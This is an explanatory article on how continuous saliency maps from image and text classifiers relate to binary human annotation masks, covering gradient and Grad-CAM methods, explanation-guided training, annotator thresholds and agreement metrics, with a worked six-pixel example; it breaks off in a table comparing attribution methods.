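# Aligning continuous model saliency with binary human explanation annotations

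## Saliency maps, human annotations and training with both

A saliency map is an array of numbers that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The parts are pixels for an image classifier, and words or the word fragments known as tokens for a text classifier. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture or sentence. In a human explanation annotation, a person who knows the right answer marks the pixels or words in the same input that justify it. Researchers compare the two to find out whether a model bases its answers on sensible evidence, and many also train models to bring the two closer together. The comparison is hard because the saliency map holds graded values and the annotation usually holds only ones and zeros.

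### How to compute a saliency map

There are many methods, and two of them come up again and again in work with human annotations. The older one uses input gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the easy case of a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for a class such as "dog". There, the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. So the saliency of a pixel is the size of its derivative, ignoring the sign:

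saliency of pixel i = | ∂(class score) / ∂(pixel i) |

A high value means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, gives the whole map. These maps have pixel-level detail but tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such stack, A₁ to Aₖ, and computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell. Averaging these derivatives over one feature map gives that map a single weight, α. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets every negative total to zero (the "ReLU"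 step), because only evidence in favour of the class is of interest:

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ)

The result is a small grid, which software stretches to the size of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. The stretched map shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but not its exact outline.

Text models offer an option that takes less computation. A transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the representation of another, and researchers often read those weights as a saliency map. This reading is disputed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human annotations, warn that attention weights do not in general explain a prediction faithfully, probably because the network has already mixed the tokens together by the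 time it weighs them.

### What people mark

In an example from *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), an annotator explains why "wild nature" is the right label for a photograph of a meadow by outlining the wildflowers. Every pixel inside an outline gets the value 1 and every other pixel gets 0, which produces a binary mask. Radiologists produce much the same thing when they circle suspicious lesions on a CT scan to support a diagnosis.

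For text, annotators highlight words instead. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to justify why a film review was positive or negative by highlighting the words that indicate someone should or should not see the film. One example from a positive review is "the romance was enchanting". Each word in a highlighted phrase gets a 1. The main annotator went through 1,800 reviews and marked an average of 8.55 phrases per review.

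Marks of this kind are positive annotations, which show what should matter. Some projects also collect negative annotations, which show what should not matter, such as a watermark in the corner of a photograph. A region with neither is unlabelled. Many datasets have only positive marks, so a 0 in the mask can mean either that the pixel is irrelevant or only that nobody marked it.

### Training on the task and the explanation together

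Explanation-guided learning puts these annotations to use during training. In its usual form, which Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out in the survey *Going Beyond XAI*, the model minimises a sum of two terms:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The explanation loss penalises disagreement between the model's saliency map and the human annotation, and the weight λ sets how much that disagreement counts. The survey adds an optional third term for general preferences, such as sparse maps. Training uses gradients, so the explanation method must be differentiable. Input gradients, Grad-CAM and attention all are, which largely explains their popularity here.

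The main reason to train this way is to stop models from using shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It did well on more pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. They corrected the model by adding male nurses and female doctors to the training set, which raised accuracy to 90% on a more balanced test set. That method requires suitable new data, whereas an explanation loss is meant to correct the model by adding human annotations to the existing data.

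The classic demonstration is in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which added a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on the plain MNIST test set. Ross and colleagues then marked the squares as irrelevant and penalized the sum of the squared input gradients over the marked pixels. With this penalty, the network matched its accuracy on plain MNIST.

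They penalised gradients in irrelevant places but did not try to enlarge them in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and in a confident model it may rightly be close to zero. Only 0, not 1, was therefore a meaningful target for their saliency values. They also could not choose λ by accuracy on held-out data, as is usual, because held-out data from the same source contains the same shortcut. They advise raising λ until the explanation and task terms have about the same magnitude. If λ is much higher, the explanation term dominates and the network does no better than guessing.

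That test was easy, though, because the shortcut was artificial and sat in a corner away from the digit, and the annotation covered it exactly. Results on ordinary data are more mixed. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that adding an explanation loss often does no better than training on labels alone, partly because saliency maps are unreliable and partly because the explanation loss and the label loss can pull the model's parameters in different directions.

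Some researchers want readable explanations for their own sake, even if accuracy only stays the same. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a text model to focus its attention on the words that annotators had marked as hateful or offensive. The overlap between attention and marks, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for the same type of model without this training. Accuracy was 0.696, compared with 0.690. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports a similar result for a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs. Its validation accuracy stayed about the same, while its saliency became more concentrated in the clinically relevant regions. Such maps may be much more useful to a doctor or content moderator who has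 to check the model's output, but they are safe to use only if they accurately show what the model relied on.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how well it agrees with what people marked or expect, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

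A heatmap can also be implausible but still a good guide to what a network is doing, as when the doctor–nurse network's heatmap highlighted a nurse's hairstyle. No sensible person would name hair as the reason for the label. Training only for more plausible heatmaps could have removed this warning about the network.

Comparing a saliency map with a human mask can only measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore alter the input instead of relying on annotators. DeYoung and colleagues, for instance, delete the words that an explanation highlights and measure how much the model's confidence falls. Every such test is a proxy, because the model's reasoning process is not observable. According to *Enhancing Understanding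 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary across tasks and models.

In the hate speech experiment, overlap with human marks roughly quadrupled, but the explanations did not become consistently more faithful. The drop in confidence after deleting the attended words shrank from 0.447 to 0.417, which means the explanations were slightly less faithful on this test. The trained model did better than before on a companion test, which measures whether the attended words alone suffice for the prediction.

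Ross and colleagues argue that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. The case for using explanation-guided learning against shortcuts depends on this condition. Where it fails, training may improve the heatmap and leave the shortcut in place. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by planting shortcuts in images, and found that closer agreement with the annotation does not reliably change the evidence the model uses.

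### Three problems with the annotations

Even someone who cares only about plausibility has to decide what it means for a map to agree with a mask. In their 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues list three obstacles:

- The boundaries are inaccurate. A precise outline takes time and money, so annotators draw a rough one. In the meadow photograph it cuts off the edges of the wildflowers, which may well matter to the prediction.
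- The regions are incomplete. People mark enough to convince someone and then stop. The same annotator missed one wildflower altogether.
- The values follow a different distribution. A saliency map has continuous values, with peaks and slopes, while the mask jumps from 0 to 1.

This section is about the mismatch in values, which is hard to separate cleanly from the other two. At the edge of a flower, for example, the annotator's line could have fallen a few pixels further out. A value of 0.5 there would record that doubt accurately, but the binary format allows only 0 or 1. Omissions cause a similar problem, because a phrase that one annotator leaves at 0 is often marked 1 by another. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they did not need to "go out of your way to mark everything", and the annotators interpreted this very differently. In a comparison of four annotators, the least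 thorough marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. The most thorough annotator caught 80% of the phrases that the least thorough marked, but the least thorough caught only 40% of the phrases that the most thorough marked.

Annotations usually stay binary even when several people's marks are combined. If two out of three annotators mark a word, the natural summary is 0.67, but the standard majority vote turns it into a 1. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, object that this discards real differences of judgement, especially in subjective tasks like recognising hate speech.

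### Six pixels

A row of six pixels that crosses one wildflower will serve as an example for the later formulas. The row has an annotator's mask and saliency maps from two models. Each map is divided by its largest value, so it peaks at 1.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Map A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Map B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

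Which map agrees better with the mask depends on the formula used to compare them, and anyone who wants to score the maps, or train a model to improve them, has to choose that formula first. Map A's three highest values are on the three marked pixels, but it also gives saliency to pixels outside the mask, and pixel 6 gets nearly as much as pixel 5. Map B gives no saliency outside the mask, but it misses two of the three marked pixels. Pixel 6 might be background that the first model wrongly uses, or the tip of a petal that a hasty outline cut off, and the mask doesn't show which.

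## Why saliency values are continuous and human annotations binary

Saliency values are continuous because of the arithmetic that produces them, whereas human annotation masks are binary because of the tools annotators use and the limited work they can reasonably be asked to do.

### Where the fractions come from

An input gradient is a rate of change, and a rate of change can take any value. Take a toy classifier with only two pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

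class score = 3 × (pixel 1) + 0.5 × (pixel 2)

The derivative is 3 for pixel 1 and 0.5 for pixel 2. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels by their influence on the score, and rounding the derivatives to yes or no would leave only two levels, too few for a ranking. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute value.

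These derivatives are measured in score points per unit of brightness, and both units are arbitrary. If the software stores brightness as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the derivatives of the same classifier shrink to about 0.012 and 0.002. Doubling the weights that produce every class score doubles the derivatives, but the classifier still picks the same class.

A pixel's gradient also differs from its contribution to the score. Suppose pixel 1 is dark (0.1) and pixel 2 is bright (0.8). Pixel 1 adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points to the score and pixel 2 adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so pixel 2 contributes more despite its smaller gradient. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the input. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on reducing noise in gradient maps, notes that this makes sense if importance means a contribution to the total score. The drawback is that a pixel with value 0, such as one in the black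 pupil of an eye, always gets a saliency of 0.

Integrated Gradients is a more careful version of the same idea. It starts from a baseline image, often all black, turns it gradually into the real one, and averages the gradient along the way. In the notation of Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, put into words:

saliency of pixel i = (pixel i − baseline pixel i) × average of ∂(class score) / ∂(pixel i) along the path

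The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

Grad-CAM's fractions come from a weighted sum. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps, and three neighbouring cells hold 0, 2 and 3 in the first map and 4, 1 and 0 in the second. If the averaged gradients give the maps weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sums are −0.8, 0.8 and 1.5. ReLU changes −0.8 to 0, and dividing by the largest value, 1.5, gives 0, 0.53 and 1.

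Enlarging the grid then adds more fractional values, so the soft edges of a Grad-CAM map come partly from image resizing. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which makes values change linearly from one cell to the next. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 × 14 grid spans 16 pixels, so even a grid of only zeros and ones would have a ramp about 16 pixels wide at every border between them.

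Both calculations can also give negative numbers. Simonyan and colleagues ignore the sign. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals because they probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. A binary mask has no equivalent of a negative value. Even a negative annotation, such as marking a watermark as irrelevant, means that its saliency should be 0, whereas a saliency of −0.4 would mean that the watermark counts as evidence against the class.

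### What a saliency of 0.5 means

Raw values are hard to compare across images. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), a study of how well classifiers trained only on image labels can locate objects, notes that the highest and lowest scores differ vastly from image to image. Researchers therefore rescale each map, usually in one of three ways:

- by maximum: value / largest value
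- min–max: (value − smallest value) / (largest value − smallest value)
- by sum: value / sum of all values, once the negative ones are gone

If the largest raw saliency value is 8 in one photograph and 0.2 in another, dividing by the maximum makes 0.5 stand for a raw value of 4 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An outlier can also change the meaning of 0.5 within one image. If one stray pixel has twice the saliency of the previous maximum, every other normalized value halves, although the model uses those pixels as before. *SmoothGrad* reports that gradient maps contain a few such outliers, and caps values at the 99th percentile.

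Min–max rescaling is also sensitive to the lowest raw value. If the raw values run from −0.1 to 0.4, a cell with no evidence either way (raw value 0) becomes 0.2. If they run from −0.4 to 0.4, the same cell becomes 0.5. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that images with an unusually low minimum are not rare, and that almost the whole picture can then count as the object. They tested several rescalings on photographs of birds, measuring how often a box drawn around the high values matched the bird. Average accuracy was 61.1% with min–max rescaling, 62.4% with division by the maximum, and 64.3% with their own method, which subtracts a chosen percentile instead of the minimum. For networks trained on images with randomly hidden patches, accuracy was 60.6% with min–max rescaling and 67.9% with their method. Each figure uses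 the cut-off that worked best for that rescaling, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain the differences.

Dividing by the sum makes each value depend on how salient the other pixels are. Map A from the six-pixel row adds up to 2.6, so its peak of 1.0 becomes 0.38, while the lone peak in Map B stays at 1. If the row also contained a second flower with the same three values as the first, Map A would add up to 4.6 and its peak would fall to 0.22. Dividing by the maximum would leave the peak at 1 with or without the second flower.

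Rescaling each image separately also gives high values to images with nothing to find. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in an image, demonstrates this by adding artificial tags to some photographs. On photographs without the tag, the average map value reached 0.44 for one kind of tag when each image was min–max rescaled separately, but was as low as 0.0003 in one case when the limits were shared across images. A value of 0.5 can mean the same thing in every image only if the limits are shared, but most work with human masks rescales image by image.

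Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, make a more basic objection to class activation mapping (CAM), the simpler method that Grad-CAM generalises. Adding the same constant to all the class scores doesn't change a classifier's predictions, but it can change the map. For example, dividing by the maximum turns values of 1, 2 and 4 into 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but if 4 is first added to each value, the results are 0.63, 0.75 and 1. Min–max rescaling removes this problem, but CAM can still give a cell a value of 0 when changing that part of the image would change the prediction.

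Their alternative, CALM, builds the location of the evidence into the network as a probability. Each value is the probability that the evidence was at that location and the model predicted the right class. This is much easier to explain, but CALM loses some classification accuracy. The value still isn't the probability that a person would mark the pixel. The values over all locations add up to at most 1, so if 200 locations are equally informative, none can exceed 0.005.

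Eye-movement researchers also use the term "saliency map", but the values in their maps have a clearer scale. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) recommends treating those maps as probabilities of where people look, so a region with twice the value should attract twice as many glances. Rescaled gradient or Grad-CAM values can't be interpreted this way.

### The shape of the distribution

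A binary mask contains only 0s and 1s, while saliency values can fall anywhere between them after min–max rescaling. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (Brahimi, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2019) plotted the distribution of these rescaled values for photographs of leaves. For gradients, Grad-CAM and Deep Taylor, most values were very close to 0 and the counts fell gradually towards 1, so the distribution has no obvious cut-off.

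Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the network one layer at a time, produced a bell-shaped distribution of values centred on 0.5. This is probably due to rescaling, because these methods keep negative contributions. If the strongest positive and negative values are about equally large, rescaling turns a value of "no effect" into 0.5. The photographs showed leaves cut out against a black background, which may have increased the number of values near 0 for the other methods.

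The shape also varies with the data and the model. In the 2020 localisation study, CAM maps had sharper peaks on the OpenImages dataset than on ImageNet, and one training method tended to flatten them. The best cut-off differed widely between datasets and architectures.

Bhusal and colleagues measured how concentrated saliency is with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every pixel has the same saliency and close to 1 if a single pixel has all of it. They averaged it over 1,000 test images from each of three datasets:

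| Map and training | Clothing (FMNIST) | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Larger photos (ImageNette) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

A binary mask that covers a fraction p of the image has a concentration index of 1 − p, so a mask over a fifth of the image scores 0.8. An ordinary gradient map is about as concentrated as a mask over half the image. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, can bring the maps closer to the concentration of a typical mask without any human annotations. Some of the mismatch therefore depends on how the network was trained and which explanation method the researcher chose.

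### How people mark

Annotators can also mark an input with scribbles or boxes. Scribbles are quicker than outlines, since a few strokes over the relevant part are enough, but they leave most of that part at 0. Boxes, by contrast, set some of the background to 1. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes because they cost much less than exact outlines, and sets every pixel inside a box to 1. A round flower fills 79% of the tightest box around it, so about a fifth of the ones are background.

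In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), annotators see the model's graded heatmap but answer yes-or-no questions about it. In a gender recognition task, they first judge whether the highlighted area shows enough to classify the person. They then check whether it includes any contextual object, such as a bicycle, and correct the map if necessary.

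Human annotations are usually binary partly because yes-or-no marking is cheaper and faster than scoring. An image 224 pixels square has 50,176 pixels, too many for a person to score one at a time. People also lack a shared scale for importance. A network's saliency value of 0.7 comes from a defined calculation, but annotators have no procedure for arriving at that number, and two who choose it may mean different things. Some projects collect graded judgements, but most use yes-or-no marking to avoid this problem. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because each annotator still has to decide how important something must be before marking it.

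Sometimes the annotation instructions determine whether a word gets a 0 or a 1. *PALRACE* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset, let each participant mark at most five words per passage, so a sixth word got a 0 even if it was highly relevant. Dozens of people marked each passage, and the researchers counted the marks to give every word a graded score. They then defined the five most frequently marked words as the explanation, which made the labels binary again.

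The wording of the instructions also affects what annotators mark. For film and product reviews, they can mark the evidence for a positive or negative judgement, and they tend to choose emotionally loaded words. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) argues that "evidence" would be confusing for common-sense questions, so it told annotators to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. This is close to a mental deletion test, but the mark doesn't record how much the annotator's confidence would fall.

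### A private threshold

A simple model makes it clearer what a mask leaves out. Suppose an annotator has some sense of how important each pixel is, written u₁ to uₙ, and marks every pixel whose importance exceeds a private threshold t:

mask at pixel i = 1 if uᵢ > t, otherwise 0

Now suppose that the annotator of the wildflower row feels exactly the importance shown in Map A: 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3. The mask then depends on t:

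| Threshold t | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.35 gives the mask from the original example. The model and the annotator agree completely, yet the map differs from the mask at five of the six pixels. Training the model to output 1 at pixel 5, where both assign 0.4, would move it away from the annotator's opinion.

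Many other importance ratings would produce the same mask. For example, an annotator could rate each flower pixel 0.9 and everything else 0.8, with a threshold of 0.85. The mask shows only that the annotator considers every marked pixel more important than every unmarked one. It doesn't show how pixels rank within either group or how much any two pixels differ in importance.

A binary mask orders only some pairs of pixels. Six pixels form 15 pairs, and a mask with three ones and three zeros orders 3 × 3 = 9 of them. In a large image where the annotator marks a fraction p of the pixels, the share of ordered pairs is about 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is a tenth and never much above half. Map A has all nine pairs in the right order. Map B has three in the right order and ties on the other six, because it gives 0 to pixels 3 and 5 as well as to the background.

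Real annotators are less consistent than this. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) proposed a related model in which the annotator knows how a good classifier would weigh the evidence but chooses partly at random what to highlight.

The film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues collected allow a rough check of the threshold model. If two annotators ranked all phrases alike and differed only in their thresholds, the less strict one would mark everything the stricter one did. The most thorough annotator marked about 11 phrases per review, and the least thorough about 5. Under the model, the most thorough would therefore mark 100% of the phrases the least thorough marked, and the least thorough would mark roughly 45% of the phrases the most thorough marked. The actual figures were 80% and 40%. Different thresholds could therefore explain much of the disagreement, and different rankings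 or chance could explain the rest.

The threshold model probably overstates how much we can infer from a mask. It assumes that people judge each pixel or word separately, but they may stop once they have marked enough to make their case. If a review calls a film "enchanting" in the first line and "delightful" in the last, an annotator may highlight only the first. Both words matter equally, so even ranking the marked word above the unmarked one is wrong here.

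### What a 0 can mean

An annotator may leave a pixel or word at 0 because it is irrelevant, because they overlooked it, or because they had already marked enough to convince someone. Irrelevant background should get no saliency, while an overlooked petal should get about as much as the petals next to it. There may be no correct value for evidence the annotator didn't need, since a model that uses both "enchanting" and "delightful" is as sensible as one that uses either word alone.

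Strict quality control can make zeros of this last kind more common. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) asked for marks that were compact and sufficient, meaning a person could get the answer from the marked words alone, but deliberately did not ask for all the relevant words. Senior annotators scored every set of marks on both criteria and sent weak ones back for correction. Sets that still failed after three rounds were discarded. A relevant but redundant word should end up at 0 under these rules.

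*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets with human explanations, considers such incomplete marks valid as explanations. It warns against using them to judge a method meant to find all the relevant words, because the method would be penalized for finding relevant words that annotators left unmarked. It also advises researchers not to guess from a dataset's general description whether the marks are complete, and asks dataset creators to publish their exact instructions to annotators.

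A model may also need words that a person does not. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested human highlights on models ranging from logistic regression to the language model RoBERTa, and concluded that an explanation resembling human highlights does not necessarily contain what a model needs for its prediction. A word can therefore be correctly labeled 0 as a description of human reasoning and still matter a great deal to the model.

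Negative annotations remove the ambiguity at the pixels they cover. In RES, Gao and colleagues penalise the model only at pixels marked positive or negative.

Drawing errors add to the mismatch, and they occur at the object's edge, where the saliency values and the annotation already disagree most. If an outline around a round flower 80 pixels across is 4 pixels too tight all the way round, it leaves out 19% of the flower. An enlarged Grad-CAM map slopes from high to low across this missing ring, so a pixel there may have a saliency of 0.5 but a target of 0. The difference could come from the resizing, the outline or the model's actual use of background.

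Missing a whole flower is worse because it can also distort the comparison inside the mask. Suppose the marked flower has a raw saliency of 6 and the overlooked one has 10. Dividing by the maximum gives the overlooked flower 1, where the mask has 0, and the marked flower 0.6, where the mask has 1. The model then appears to be wrong about both flowers because the annotator missed one.

### When the map and the mask concern different questions

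Even a precise and complete mask can disagree with a faithful map if the annotator and the researcher had different questions in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) sorts the possible questions by whether they concern a class by itself ("Why husky?") or in comparison with an alternative ("Why husky and not Shih Tzu?"), and by how broad the class is ("Why husky?" or "Why dog?"). General dog features would explain "dog", but explaining "husky" requires the fur pattern or the blue eyes. An annotator who outlines the whole animal has answered something close to "Where is the dog?"

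The choice of question can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose a pixel on the dog's nose has a gradient of 3 for both the husky score and the Shih Tzu score, while a pixel on its eye has a gradient of 2 for husky and 0.5 for Shih Tzu. The nose ranks higher for the question "Why husky?" because 3 is greater than 2. The eye ranks higher for "Why husky rather than Shih Tzu?" because subtracting the Shih Tzu gradient from the husky gradient leaves 1.5 for the eye and 0 for the nose.

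A class probability depends on the scores of all the other classes, so a saliency map computed from it includes a comparison with those classes, unlike a map computed from the raw score, as in Grad-CAM. Researchers who switch between the two can therefore change what a map explains without noticing. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score when they generated images typical of a class, because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the others fall.

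This kind of mismatch needs a different remedy from a mismatch of values. If a map and a mask differ only in their values, some rescaling or cut-off that preserves the order of the pixels will make them match. But if the annotator outlines the whole husky and the map highlights only its eyes, the dog's back has the same low saliency as the snow behind it, and no rescaling can raise one without the other. Map B might be a case like this. If pixel 4 shows the one feature that separates this wildflower from a similar species, the map is a good explanation of the choice between them, and the mask applies to a different question.

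A wrong order can arise because the questions differ, because the annotator missed something, or because the model really recognises huskies by the snow. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what the annotators were asked and which output the map explains.

Researchers can make the two questions match. To test CALM, Kim and colleagues took pairs of bird species that differ only in certain parts, such as the head and wing. They used those parts as the correct answer and compared them with maps of the difference between the two species. They also point out that finding a whole object and finding the cues that identify its class are separate tasks, although researchers routinely use the same CAM maps for both.

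It is hard to say how much of the disagreement in existing datasets comes from mismatched questions. Elisha and colleagues tested their maps by deleting the highlighted pixels and did not compare the maps with human masks. The risk of a mismatch is probably greatest where object outlines serve as explanations for classes that look alike, because the evidence that separates them may cover only a small part of the object.

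## Measuring how well a saliency map agrees with a mask

Any agreement score has to compare graded saliency values with a binary mask. It can threshold the saliency map to ones and zeros, add up the saliency inside and outside the annotator's outline, or use only the ranking of pixels by saliency. Each method loses different information, as the six-pixel wildflower row shows.

### Scoring the six pixels

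The most common method is to choose a threshold t, count every saliency value of at least t as 1 and the rest as 0, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the result and the mask:

IoU at t = (marked pixels with saliency ≥ t) / (pixels that are marked, have saliency ≥ t, or both)

At a threshold of 0.5, Map A keeps pixels 3 and 4. Both are in the mask, and the union contains three pixels, so the IoU is 2/3. At 0.35 the map matches the mask exactly and scores 1. At 0.25 it also includes pixel 6, and the IoU falls to 3/4. Map B keeps only pixel 4 at every threshold above 0, so it always scores 1/3.

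The energy score needs no threshold. It is the share of the positive saliency that falls inside the mask:

energy score = (positive saliency inside the mask) / (positive saliency in the whole image)

Map A scores 2.0/2.6 = 0.77, and Map B scores 1 because its single peak is on a marked pixel. Rao and colleagues argue that this score reflects the relative importance of each region better than IoU does, and they also use it as a training loss. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark built from computer-generated scenes, calls it Relevance Mass Accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues use a variant that sums absolute values, so a saliency of −0.4 outside the mask lowers their score but leaves the positive-only version unchanged.

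Dividing a map by its maximum has no effect on the energy score, but min–max rescaling does. Subtracting the minimum of 0.1 from every pixel of Map A raises its score from 0.77 to 0.85. The score also depends on the size of the mask. A map with equal saliency everywhere scores 0.5 if the mask covers half the image and 0.1 if it covers a tenth. Enlarging a mask can never lower the score, so an outline drawn too large can inflate a map's score.

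AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the values. It considers every pair of one marked and one unmarked pixel:

AUROC = (pairs in which the marked pixel has more saliency + half the ties) / (all such pairs)

Map A has all nine pairs in the right order and scores 1. Map B has three pairs in the right order and six ties, so it scores (3 + 6 × 0.5)/9 = 0.67. Random values score about 0.5. The score is named after the area under a curve, which gives the same result. The curve plots the share of marked pixels above a threshold against the share of unmarked pixels above it as the threshold is lowered.

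If each annotator marks the pixels whose importance exceeds a private threshold, the mask shows only that marked pixels rank above unmarked ones. AUROC measures only how well a saliency map reproduces that order, so it ignores the size of the differences. A map with 0.51 on every marked pixel and 0.50 on all the others gets a perfect AUROC, although it is almost uniform.

AUROC can also look too good when the mask is small. Suppose an annotator marks 100 pixels out of 10,000, and 500 background pixels have more saliency than any of them. The AUROC is still 0.95, because the other 9,400 background pixels rank below the marked ones. The area under the precision-recall curve is less forgiving. Precision is the share of selected pixels that are marked, and recall is the share of marked pixels that are selected. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) lowers the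 threshold in steps and computes:

precision-recall area = sum over all steps of precision × increase in recall

In the example with 500 stray pixels, this is only about 0.09. Map A scores 1. Map B first selects pixel 4, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, and then all six pixels at once, with a precision of 1/2. Its area is 1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.67. A map of random values scores roughly the fraction of the input that is marked, so this score varies between datasets.

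The last option is to compute the IoU at many thresholds and average the results:

average IoU = (IoU at t₁ + IoU at t₂ + … + IoU at tₙ) / n

Over evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, Map A averages 0.55 and Map B 0.33. The table adds a third map, made by squaring every value in Map A. Squaring keeps the pixels ranked in the same order but makes the peak stand out more.

| Score | Map A | Map A squared | Map B |
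|---|---|---|---|
| IoU at 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU at 0.35 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| IoU at 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Energy score | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Precision-recall area | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Average IoU | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Map B has the better energy score but does worse on every other metric. Squaring Map A improves its energy score, worsens its average IoU and does not change its AUROC. None of these scores is wrong, but they suit different purposes. Someone worried about a watermark in the corner will care most about saliency outside the mask and might choose the energy score. The energy score would be a bad choice for checking whether a map covers a whole tumour, because a map with one bright pixel inside the outline and no saliency elsewhere gets a perfect score.

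These differences also affect real results. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers with explanation losses, the energy score and AUROC improved most clearly, and average IoU improved less. They infer that the training moves saliency into the object more reliably than it produces object-shaped maps.

### Choosing the threshold

IoU at a single threshold remains popular because it is easy to picture. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 is also hard to manipulate if researchers choose it before seeing the results. But it can favour one explanation method over another just because their saliency values are distributed differently.

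*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven explanation methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using lesion outlines as masks. Four of them appear below. XRAI scores whole regions of an image, and LIME scores image segments by altering them and fitting a simple model to the changes in the prediction. The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients averages maps over noisy copies of the image.

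| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
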